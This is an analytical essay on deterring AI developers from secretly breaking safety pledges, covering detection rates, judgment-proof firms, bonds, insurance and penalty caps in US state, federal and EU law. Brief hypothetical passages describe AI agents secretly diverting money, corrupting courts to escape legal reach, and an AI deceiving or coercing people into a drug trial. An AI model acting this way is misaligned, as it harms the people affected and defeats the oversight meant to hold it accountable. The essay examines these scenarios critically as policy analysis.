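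There are good reasons to doubt that this applies equally to companies. If it did, raising sanctions to offset rare detection would be a poor strategy. An offender may hardly consider a year added to a twenty-year sentence, because it lies two decades away, but a billion dollars added to a fine is normally due with the rest. A company also has lawyers and accountants who can estimate a fine and compare it with the gain, whereas a young man with a gun may not calculate at all.

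Certainty of punishment deters street crime better than severity partly because police officers can prevent a robbery by standing nearby. AI developers' evaluation teams have no inspector watching them in this way. Nagin also points out that people who are arrested lose the respect of friends and family and have worse prospects, whatever the sentence. Executives can suffer these losses too, and a company's customers may leave after an investigation becomes public. If those losses are large, certainty will also matter for companies.

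The comparison does not entirely favour fines, because most of a corporate fine falls on shareholders, who seldom decide whether the company commits a breach. *How to Punish a Corporation*, an essay on the evidence from social and behavioural science, notes that the best research on punishment concerns individuals who commit street crime and violence, and calls even that research largely inconclusive. It would be rash to reject large corporate fines because long prison sentences deter less than hoped, or to assume that companies respond as Becker's formula predicts.

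In the basic model, it makes no difference whether the detection probability p rises because investigators discover more breaches or because courts punish more of those they discover. Nagin sees no reason why equal changes at different stages should deter equally, since each stage harms the offender in its own way. An investigation that exposes a skipped safety test may hurt a developer badly even if the case later fails. A regulator might therefore deter more breaches by improving discovery than by winning a larger share of cases, even if both would raise p by the same amount.

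### Estimating how often firms get caught

The formula F ≥ g/p needs a figure for p, and economists have found several indirect ways to estimate how many offences go undetected.

Bryant and Eckard (1991) used the lifespans of price-fixing cartels caught by the US authorities to estimate the chance of discovery in any one year. The longer such cartels tend to last before discovery, the lower that chance must be. Wandschneider cites their estimate of 13% to 17%, which he used to choose the odds in his experiment. At 15% a year, a cartel that ran for five years would have about a 56% chance of discovery. The estimate is probably too high for cartels in general, because it leaves out those that were never caught.

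Ormosi (2014) concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms that join cartels. He adapted a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and later nets another 100. If 20 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500. In Ormosi's version, a firm that the authorities catch a second time corresponds to a marked fish. The simple fish calculation assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch both times. This is doubtful for firms, because one that has already paid a fine may hide its next cartel better or attract closer attention.

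Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. If that scrutiny exposed nearly all their existing fraud, and if they had been no more dishonest than other companies, the rate of fraud found among them approximates the true rate among companies generally. By this comparison, only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The share would be lower if some former clients kept their frauds hidden despite the scrutiny.

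If every discovery led to punishment, a detection rate of one third would require a sanction of three times the gain, and a rate of one fifth would require five times. The earlier example of a skipped safety test assumed a 2% chance of detection and needed fifty times the gain. These estimates don't show that 2% is too low, because a skipped test could be much harder to detect than a cartel or fraud. A cartel's customers can see its prices, and a company that invents profits may run out of cash, but a skipped test need not leave any sign outside the company.

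American officials have justified cartel fines with Becker's reasoning since the late 1970s. But Connor and Miller (2018), in *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, found that although the fines were strongly related to the economic injury from a cartel, they did not follow the theory's predictions about the probability of detection and conviction. If officials do not raise fines for cartels that are harder to catch, cartel cases cannot show whether raising them would deter companies.

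### What environmental fines teach other firms

Pollution rules provide some of the best evidence on how companies respond to actual fines. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, using the mills' own discharge reports. They found that an additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds over the following year. Other mills in the state reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Friesen summarises the study as finding that past fines deterred violations more successfully than inspections did.

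Friesen notes that the measure behind this result recorded whether the regulator had fined any firm in the previous 12 months, not how large the fine was. A recent fine shows every mill that the regulator is willing to punish, so it raises the apparent chance of punishment as well as reminding managers of the cost. The result therefore does not show that severity deters more than certainty.

The mills also differed from an AI developer with something to hide because they had reported their own pollution. The regulator could find many violations by reading those reports, and the main uncertainty was whether it would act on them. The study provides encouraging evidence about what visible punishment can achieve once enforcers know about a breach, but much less evidence about breaches that firms conceal.

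### The odds that executives believe they face

A developer acts on its own estimate of p, which may be far from the true figure. Friesen avoided this problem by telling her students the odds before each choice. Researchers who study real companies usually have to guess managers' beliefs from past inspections and penalties. Because these beliefs are so hard to measure, Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, instead gave environmental managers hypothetical enforcement scenarios.

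Executives have trouble learning the true odds when punishment is rare. If each breach has a 2% chance of being punished, there is a 36% chance that fifty breaches by developers lead to no sanctions, so an executive who has never heard of a sanction cannot easily tell whether the odds are 2%, 1% or zero.

The few cases that do occur can then have a large influence. Suppose an executive's initial belief is as firm as if she had seen fifty breaches, one of them punished, a rate of 2%. If she learns of one more breach that was punished, her estimate rises to two in 51, or almost 4%, and a sanction of about $13 billion would offset the $500 million gain in the earlier example. If she instead learns of ten more breaches that went unpunished, her estimate falls to one in 60, and the sanction has to be $30 billion.

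Executives hear about rivals who are punished but not about rivals whose breaches go undetected, so public cases alone could make detection seem more common than it is. Executives who have committed several breaches without being caught may instead come to think that the risk is negligible. A given penalty could therefore have the least deterrent effect on the developers with the worst records.

Making people think punishment is more likely may not be enough on its own to deter them. In the last of Nagin's five studies, Hjalmarsson used a national survey to compare young American men's beliefs before and after they reached the age at which they would be tried as adults. On average, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Companies might respond more, for the same reasons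 that evidence about prison is generally a poor guide to the effects of fines.

A regulator that relies on rare, severe sanctions also has to keep its threat believable between cases. In the worked example, one sanction against a rival doubled the executive's estimate to almost 4%. If she then learned of fifty more breaches, all unpunished, her estimate would fall back to 2%.

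## Developers that cannot pay the penalty

A $25 billion penalty offsets a $500 million gain at a 2% chance of detection only if the developer has $25 billion to lose. It deters a developer with $10 billion no more than a $10 billion penalty would, because the developer loses everything either way. Economists call a party that cannot pay the full penalty judgment-proof. The standard model comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986).

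### Where a larger fine stops working

Let A be the assets that a developer can lose. Its actual loss if punished is either F or A, whichever is smaller. However large a fine the law states, deterrence therefore requires

pA ≥ g

which means that the detection probability must be at least g/A. For a developer with $10 billion and a possible gain of $500 million, that is 5%. At 2%, its expected penalty is $200 million and the breach leaves it $300 million ahead on average. Raising the fine from $25 billion to $250 billion would not change either figure.

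| Assets the developer can lose | Lowest detection probability that deters a $500 million gain | Largest gain that a 2% chance of detection deters |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None: even certain punishment is too small | $2 million |
| $1 billion | 50% | $20 million |
| $10 billion | 5% | $200 million |
| $25 billion | 2% | $500 million |
| $200 billion | 0.25% | $4 billion |

The 5% figure changes a little under different assumptions. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that an offender cannot use the gain itself to pay the fine. If the developer still has its $500 million when the court rules, it can lose $10.5 billion, and a detection probability of about 4.8% is enough. The required probability rises from 5% to 5.5% if courts wrongly punish 0.5% of developers that keep their pledges, or to about 8% if the penalty arrives five years late and the developer discounts future losses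 at 10% a year.

The ceiling also removes marginal deterrence. If skipping one test and skipping every test both cost the developer its whole $10 billion, a developer that has skipped one faces no larger penalty for skipping the rest.

Shavell wrote about accidents rather than broken promises. His main example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering building a nuclear plant, which could do billions of dollars of damage. Because the utility ignores all losses above $100 million, it may build the plant when it should not, or run it with too little care. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million precaution would cut the chance of one from 3% to 2%. The precaution saves the public $10 million on average. If the utility must pay for any accident regardless of fault, the precaution saves it only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so it does not take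 the precaution. Shavell found that firms with very few assets take no care under this rule.

The utility takes the precaution under a negligence rule, which makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. Spending the $2 million frees it from liability and so removes a 3% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $3 million. A penalty for breaking a safety pledge works in the same way, because a developer that keeps the pledge owes nothing even if an accident follows. Limited assets therefore weaken such a penalty less than they weaken a rule that makes developers pay for all the harm they cause. This advantage shrinks if developers that keep their pledges are sometimes penalized by mistake.

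### What Anthropic and OpenAI could pay

Anthropic could pay a $25 billion fine. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the prospectus a company files before going public in the United States. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131 billion. On November 19 it sold shares for another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, or more than $100 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). The lower figures add up to about $200 billion, less whatever the company has spent since.

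With $200 billion at stake and a 2% chance of detection, a penalty could deter Anthropic from any breach worth up to $4 billion. Some breaches might be worth more. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz notes, so a new model that raised sales by 25% for three months would bring in an extra $4.2 billion. The cost of running the model would offset some of that, but customers won in those months might stay for years.

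Anthropic has also committed much of its money to computing capacity. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in total, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion (70%). If the business does well, Anthropic can pay these bills from revenue, which came to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But if it fails, its suppliers will claim whatever cash is left, and a purely punitive fine ranks behind the claims of ordinary creditors in an American liquidation.

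OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, but Dina gives its operating loss for the quarter as about $13.5 billion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and another $40 billion in 2027. At this year's rate, it uses up $10 billion, all the developer's assets in the example, in less than 12 weeks. A penalty may arrive years after a breach, so its effect depends on how much money the developer will have when the court rules, and neither company's present balance is a good guide to that.

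### Why a trillion-dollar valuation is not a trillion dollars

A company's market value is a poor guide to the fine it could pay. Investors value Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a $25 billion fine looks small beside either figure. But market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it reflects what buyers hope the company will earn over many years. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. CBS News reports that the price reached $114.99 on the first day and had dropped to about $95 by mid-afternoon. That drop took some $360 billion off the company's value within hours without changing how much cash it had.

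A court can seize a developer's cash and sell its securities or equipment, but it cannot sell the research staff, who are free to leave. AI developers have also tended to rent their computers. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, OpenAI had no debt and spent only $46 million a quarter on equipment and other capital goods. It therefore probably has little physical property for a court to auction. Its model weights might fetch a high price, but auctioning them could give a dangerous system to a careless buyer.

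Market value still matters for deterrence because owners are deterred by what they could lose, whether or not the state collects the fine. Owners of a company worth $1.4 trillion would sell new shares to pay a $25 billion fine rather than let it go bankrupt. They can do this only while investors are willing to buy. OpenAI has had to give investors more time to complete an already scaled-back $20 billion funding round, and Dina reports that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. A $25 billion fine is 2% of the valuation it seeks but more than the entire round, and the company would need to raise the money just after news of a serious breach.

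The law could let a developer pay in shares instead. In 1981 the legal scholar John Coffee proposed "equity fines", in which a convicted company issues new shares to a public fund that can sell them later. A $25 billion fine on a company worth $1.4 trillion would take about 1.8% of its shares. The company would not have to raise cash, and its owners would bear the fine through the dilution of their holdings. But the state would own part of a developer it is supposed to police, at least until the fund sold the shares. If the share price collapses when the breach becomes public, the fund will need far more shares, and no number of shares can cover a fine larger than the company's value.

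### Start-ups, subsidiaries and parent companies

A start-up may have a few million dollars in the bank but could become worth billions if its next model succeeds. Its gain from a breach can easily exceed everything it owns, so even certain punishment may not deter it. Punishment may also fail to deter an older developer that is about to run out of money, because it has little left to lose and skipping a test to release a model sooner may be its only hope of survival.

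Large companies are harder to bankrupt. Google develops its models inside Alphabet, whose net profit in 2024 was about $100 billion. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Whether that money is available to pay a penalty depends on which company owes the penalty. Limited liability means that shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts, even when the only shareholder is a parent company.

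Suppose a parent with $200 billion puts its riskiest AI work into a subsidiary with $1 billion. If only the subsidiary is liable for the fine, deterring a breach that gains $500 million takes a 50% chance of detection, compared with 0.25% if the parent is liable too. Making the parent liable can therefore deter breaches as much as a two-hundredfold increase in the chance of detection.

A developer can also shrink its own assets without setting up a subsidiary, by borrowing against its property and paying the proceeds to shareholders. Lenders then have first claim on whatever remains. Dina reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic plan to borrow to finance their growth, for ordinary business reasons, but any secured debt still puts lenders ahead of whoever is trying to collect a penalty. Legislators could give safety penalties priority over secured loans. Lenders would then have a reason to look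 into a developer's safety record, but they would also charge more interest, which would leave the developer with less to lose.

### Performance bonds

A performance bond addresses the risk that a developer's money will be gone by the time a court rules. The developer deposits money or other assets with an independent party in advance and forfeits them if it breaks its pledge. The developer cannot spend the deposit on computing power, and other creditors cannot take it if the bond has first claim. The developer may also be punished sooner, because nobody has to collect the money from it.

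A developer that cannot pay the penalty cannot post an equivalent bond either. The deposit has to satisfy the same condition as any other sanction, so at a 2% chance of detection it must be $25 billion, which a developer with $10 billion cannot post. If the deposit earned four percentage points a year less than the money would earn in the business, the bond would cost a developer that could post it $1 billion a year, twice the gain it was meant to remove. The deposit must also stay in place for as long as a breach might come to light, which for a skipped test could be many years.

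Shares would be cheaper to deposit than cash, but their price would fall when the breach became public, just when the bond was needed. The developer could instead pay a bank or a specialist company, called a surety, to guarantee the sum. A surety that pays out normally has the right to recover the money from the developer, so it would ask for collateral and might inspect the developer's work. It would probably refuse to guarantee $25 billion for a developer worth $10 billion.

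Shavell points out that requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets can shut out careful firms. A chemical plant, for example, might risk losses of several million dollars while its expected loss is only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude firms that could readily pay $100,000 and would run the plant carefully enough. A large bond would similarly leave AI development to companies that already have tens of billions of dollars. It would select developers by wealth rather than by how carefully they work, though some people would welcome fewer developers on safety grounds.

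A bond works best for a narrow promise with a clear test for whether the developer has broken it. If the promise is vague, the developer could lose $25 billion over a misunderstanding, which gives it a strong reason not to promise anything.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover what a developer cannot pay, but judgment-proof firms seldom want it. In one of Shavell's examples, a party with $30,000 considers full cover against a $100,000 liability. Seventy percent of the premium would go toward the $70,000 that it could not have paid anyway. Shavell shows that risk-averse parties buy no cover if their wealth is below a certain level, and risk-neutral parties never buy any if their assets are less than the possible loss. The law can require them to buy it, as most American states require drivers to do.

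*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot. An insurer that can observe care charges careless clients more, so they take proper care to lower their premiums. Otherwise, the premium is the same however careful the client is. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover. Without insurance, it would inspect its plant often to protect its $200 million. With full cover, it might skip the inspections because the insurer would pay for any accident.

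An insurer is also an outsider, so it would seldom notice a hidden breach. Suppose the developer with $10 billion has to insure against the full $25 billion penalty and pays the same premium whether or not it runs the promised tests. Its expected penalty for skipping them falls from $200 million to nothing. Compulsory insurance would then deter the developer less than leaving it unable to pay the full penalty. Making the developer pay the first $10 billion of any penalty would restore its original incentive but not strengthen it.

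An insurer could demand access to test records as a condition of cover, making it a private inspector with its own money at stake. The main benefit of requiring insurance for safety pledges would therefore be better detection rather than the insurer's ability to pay. Fine-insured bounties go further by combining insurance against fines with payments to people who expose violations. But courts may refuse to enforce insurance against deliberate wrongdoing, on the ground that nobody should be able to insure a plan to break the law.

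Insurers' capacity to pay is also limited. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry. That warning concerns damage from accidents, whereas a fixed penalty for a breach is easier to insure because the insurer knows the most it could have to pay.

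### Making owners and executives pay

Courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil", holding shareholders, including parent companies, liable for what a company did. Shavell argues that extending liability to others reduces risk to the extent that they have assets of their own and can control the firm's behaviour. The case for making a parent company pay is strong because it usually has its own assets and can control the subsidiary by appointing its directors and demanding to see its records.

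Outside investors often can't prevent or detect a breach. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. Someone who buys ordinary shares has no say in whether staff run a safety test, and could not find out whether they did. If such investors became personally liable for penalties, the rich and cautious ones would sell, perhaps to people with fewer assets to lose. Liability makes more sense for an investor that has a seat on the board or the power to block a release.

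Executives do have control, but their gains and losses may differ greatly from their company's. Suppose the chief executive owns 1% of the developer with $10 billion, a stake worth $100 million. The breach earns that person $5 million, while a 2% chance of losing the stake costs $2 million on average. A personal penalty has to cover the $3 million difference, so at the same odds it must be $150 million. A salaried head of safety testing could not pay that, though a billionaire founder could.

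Courts can imprison people who cannot pay a fine, and Polinsky and Shavell treat prison as the main alternative when fines are not enough. They show that its high social cost matters much less if courts imprison only people at fault and the threat persuades everyone to comply, because then nobody goes to prison. Evidence on street crime also suggests that the sentence need not be very long.

Holding executives personally liable is difficult because a prosecutor may be able to show that a company skipped a test but not which executive knew. Criminal courts demand stronger evidence than civil ones, and senior managers can arrange not to receive bad news. If prosecutors could prove an executive's part in only half of the breaches they proved against companies, the personal detection probability would fall to 1%, and the fine in the example would have to double to $300 million. Unless the law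 forbids it, companies may also reimburse executives for fines, and the money then comes out of the same limited company assets as before. Pay that is deferred for several years and forfeited if a breach emerges avoids some of these problems. It works like a small performance bond, and a contract can set a lower standard of proof than a criminal court.

### Loss of a licence

If developers needed a licence to train or sell advanced models, a regulator could punish a breach by revoking the licence. The developer would then lose future profits, which a court cannot collect. A developer might have $10 billion in cash and a business whose future profits are worth another $40 billion. It could not pay a $25 billion fine from its cash, but a 2% chance of losing the $40 billion is an expected loss of $800 million, which is more than the $500 million it would gain from the breach.

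Closing a business, unlike fining it, destroys much of what the owners lose. Customers lose a service they may depend on and blameless employees lose their jobs, so a developer that hospitals or government departments rely on may not believe the threat. The threat also deters a failing developer least, because its future profits are worth little. A suspension of a few months, or a ban on releasing new models, would be less destructive and easier to believe, though the developer would lose less. A regulator would also have to stop the owners from moving the staff and model weights to a new company with a clean record.

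### Harm too great for any court

None of these remedies can make a developer pay for a disaster that kills most people or destroys the legal system. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A developer would suffer in such a disaster too, so it has some reason to prevent one, but it would weigh only its own losses, and the threat of a lawsuit afterwards would not add to its incentive.

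This problem does little to weaken a penalty for the breach itself. If skipping the tests has a one in a thousand chance of ending in such a disaster, courts will still exist in the other 999 cases, so the expected penalty falls by only 0.1%. But someone still has to find the breach before the disaster happens.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts use cases about moderate harms to penalize developers for risking much larger ones. A court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the developer took at the same time, meaning the risk of harm so great that nobody could pay for it. In one of his examples, an AI system cannot honestly recruit enough people for a risky drug trial, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. The developer can compensate those who fell ill, but it also released a system that would coerce people and could have done something far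 worse. Ordinary damages would not include anything for that larger risk.

The size of the award follows the same reasoning as Becker's multiplier. Suppose that releasing a system carries a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, and that a court values the catastrophe at $100 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose also that the same fault has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million in damage. To charge the developer $1 billion on average for the risk of catastrophe, the court must add $10 billion to the $50 million whenever the smaller accident happens. If only half of such accidents lead to a successful lawsuit, it must add $20 billion.

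This proposal makes a developer pay for a catastrophic risk while courts still exist to collect the money. It also gives developers a reason to reduce the risk in ways that no regulator has thought of. But the court has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more. An estimate of one in a million would cut the $10 billion award to $1 billion.

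The proposal also depends on small and large accidents having the same causes. A developer might cheaply prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, and so escape most of the charge. Some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first. The award in the example is 200 times the damage, which may exceed constitutional limits on punitive damages. It also equals the total assets of a developer with $10 billion. Weil therefore also favours compulsory liability insurance, which again raises the question of what insurers can see and how much they can pay.

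Most hidden breaches would never reach a court by this route, because skipping a test usually hurts nobody. But if an accident happens, the injured people's lawyers can demand the developer's internal records and may discover the missing test. Weil's proposal would give them a much stronger incentive to search those records.

### A breach that puts the developer beyond punishment

A breach might also succeed so well that nobody can punish the developer afterwards. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer then working at OpenAI, raised this problem when discussing promises that people make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and must keep after it does. AGI here means AI that can do most things people can do.

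O'Keefe imagines two leading developers, X and Y, considering a bargain to adopt the same minimum safety measures instead of racing, and to split the profits from AGI whichever of them built it. Companies act only through agents, which today are mostly human employees. After AGI, Y might act through an AI agent that aims to maximize the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earned money and sent it directly to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X could not collect it even if it discovered the scheme. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts, or make a lawsuit so expensive that X could not afford to win. X foresees this, so it refuses the bargain and both companies keep racing.

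This is the judgment-proof problem in a different form. In Shavell's model, a firm cannot pay because it is poor, whereas Y in O'Keefe's example may be immensely rich but have almost no assets within a court's reach. Companies have hidden assets from creditors for centuries without AGI, but AI agents that can earn money, move it and argue in court would make this far easier.

Power of this kind also increases the gain from a breach, which probably matters more than the escape from punishment. Suppose that secretly breaking a pledge gives a developer a 10% chance of a decisive lead, which it values at $1 trillion and which would put it beyond the reach of any court. In the other 90% of cases, it gains the usual $500 million and faces the usual 2% chance of detection. The breach is worth about $100 billion on average. The developer can be punished only if it fails to gain the lead, so the penalty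 would have to be about $5.6 trillion to deter the breach, more than twice the combined valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The figures are invented, but the ambition is real. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A developer that believes this will put a very high value on doing so first. It does not follow that one company could gain enough power to ignore the courts, since governments have armies and rivals may be only months behind. But even a small chance of gaining that power could outweigh a financial penalty.

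O'Keefe's remedy is to build AI agents that obey the law even when their owners would profit from breaking it. X and Y would agree in advance to use only such agents, to treat their bargain as binding on those agents, and to allow inspections designed so that neither company could steal the other's secrets. They would also guard against one side having far better AI lawyers than the other. O'Keefe concedes the agreement would probably have gaps, but thinks it would give each side much more assurance than it could otherwise have.

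Critics have pointed out that a developer that needs inspections to keep it honest has every reason to subvert them. They also ask why inspectors who could verify that an AI system obeys the law could not check directly that it will not harm the other party to an agreement. One advantage of a legal test is that the parties can agree to it without agreeing on what counts as harm. But a promise to build only law-abiding agents is itself a safety pledge that outsiders would find hard to check. If a breach could put a developer beyond punishment, inspectors would have to detect it while courts could still stop the developer, because a larger fine or a forfeited bond would matter little to a company that no longer needed the money.

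## Legal limits on the size of penalties

In the running example, a developer gains $500 million by secretly skipping promised tests, and enforcers punish such a breach 2% of the time, so the sanction must be at least $25 billion to remove the profit. Anthropic could pay that much, but American AI safety laws cap penalties at a few million dollars. A legislature that wanted a far higher cap would have to consider whether the courts would uphold it.

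### Million-dollar caps in the states

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a public database of AI laws, a developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own safety framework. Skipping a test is therefore a violation if the developer promised that test in its framework.

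The penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. A smaller company that trains a very large model must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act sets no fine for breaking these rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has almost the same list of violations, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The Act lets the Attorney General sue but gives private parties no right to do so. Illinois chose the same amounts in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, and only its Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In Illinois, failing to obtain the required independent audit is also a violation,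 according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The audit requirement begins in 2028.

A $1 million fine cannot deter the breach in the example even if detection is certain, because the developer would still keep $499 million. At a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $20,000, or $60,000 for a later violation in New York or Illinois. A fine this small deters mainly because customers and investors will read about the lawsuit that comes with it.

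Legislators had considered larger sums. A California Assembly committee analysis records that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces an earlier version of the RAISE Act with a $10 million penalty. SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the limits at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million, still less than the gain in the example. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that the state's Attorney General conceded at the signing of the Illinois law that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

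An attorney general can raise the total by counting more violations. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations when a breach covers several tests or models. If a developer skipped five promised tests on each of four models, the Attorney General could argue for 20 violations and $20 million in penalties. In New York, 20 violations would bring up to $58 million if every one after the first were penalized as a later violation. In California, it would take 500 violations to match the $500 million gain and 25,000 to reach $25 billion.

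Older consumer laws allow courts to count a very large number of violations. California can seek up to $2,500 for each act of deceptive marketing, and its courts have counted individual messages. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. SB 53 leaves such laws in place. If a developer falsely told ten million customers that it had tested a model, and a court counted each message separately, the maximum penalty would be $25 billion. These laws do not help if the developer never mentioned the test to customers.

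### Daily penalties in the federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on AI safety pledges, but two related proposals would let penalties accumulate daily. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers would owe up to $1 million per day for violating its safety requirements. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that in July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of the draft into a bill. The House referred it to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

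*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill, would cap penalties at $1 million per violation and count each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who had opted in to the reporting system could sue for penalties and ask a court to order compliance.

If a developer hid its skipped tests for a year, the maximum penalty would be $365 million, still less than the gain. The maximum would equal the gain after 500 days and reach about $1.8 billion after five years. At that point, a 27% chance of detection would be enough to deter the developer. If the developer discounts future losses at 10% a year and pays at the end of the five years, the chance would have to be 44%. The maximum would take 68 years to reach $25 billion.

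If each day counts as a separate violation, a developer that has skipped a test has a reason to run it late, because doing so stops the penalty from growing. But the developer's lawyers could argue that the violation happened only once, on the day of release. Prosecutors would reply that it continued until someone ran the test. A bill that explicitly adopted the prosecutors' reading would be a stronger deterrent than one that left the question to a judge.

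The bill's largest fines would punish developers that disobeyed an order to suspend a model. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. A company could hide this breach by secretly using a suspended model in its own laboratories. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The maximum fine for disobeying a single order throughout would therefore be $900 million, and the expected fine would offset a $500 million gain if the chance of detection were at least 56%.

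The bill is weaker than SB 53 in one respect, because it forbids only knowingly false statements by a developer in the reports that accompany new models. SB 53 forbids any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. Proving what a company knew is difficult, so the federal wording would probably make breaches less likely to be detected, even as counting violations by the day raised the penalty.

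Both proposals would displace some state laws. According to Roll Call, the June draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about their use. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. The July bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A developer would then face a higher maximum penalty for a long-lasting breach than under current state law, but a state probably could not add a turnover-based fine to its own safety law. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws,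 so states could still sue over deceptive marketing.

### Fines based on turnover in the European Union

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties under the Act, which for the most powerful models include testing, managing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model. It can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission, but only the Commission can impose these fines.

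For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is $1.5 billion, which deters the $500 million breach if the chance of detection is at least 33%. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would reach roughly $50 billion for the year if its fourth-quarter revenue matched its third. For Alphabet, whose annual revenue is above $400 billion, the maximum would be at least $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group, and a detection chance of about 4% would be enough. Because the limit depends on a company's size rather than its gain from a breach, it is least useful against a start-up with little revenue and much to gain.

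| Law or bill | Maximum penalty in the case described | Detection probability needed to deter a $500 million gain | Largest gain deterred at 2% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None is enough | $20,000 |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, one later violation | $3 million | None is enough | $60,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting one year | $365 million | None is enough | $7.3 million |
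| FRONTIER Act, disobeying a 90-day emergency order | $900 million | 56% | $18 million |
| EU AI Act, $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | 33% | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting five years | $1.8 billion | 27% | $37 million |

*The daily penalties assume that a court counts every day as one violation.*

The Commission considers how long an infringement lasted when it sets the EU fine, but the fine does not accrue daily and cannot exceed the 3% limit. The Commission might treat breaches involving three models as three infringements and seek up to $4.5 billion, which would reduce the probability of detection needed for deterrence to 11%. The provider would challenge that in court.

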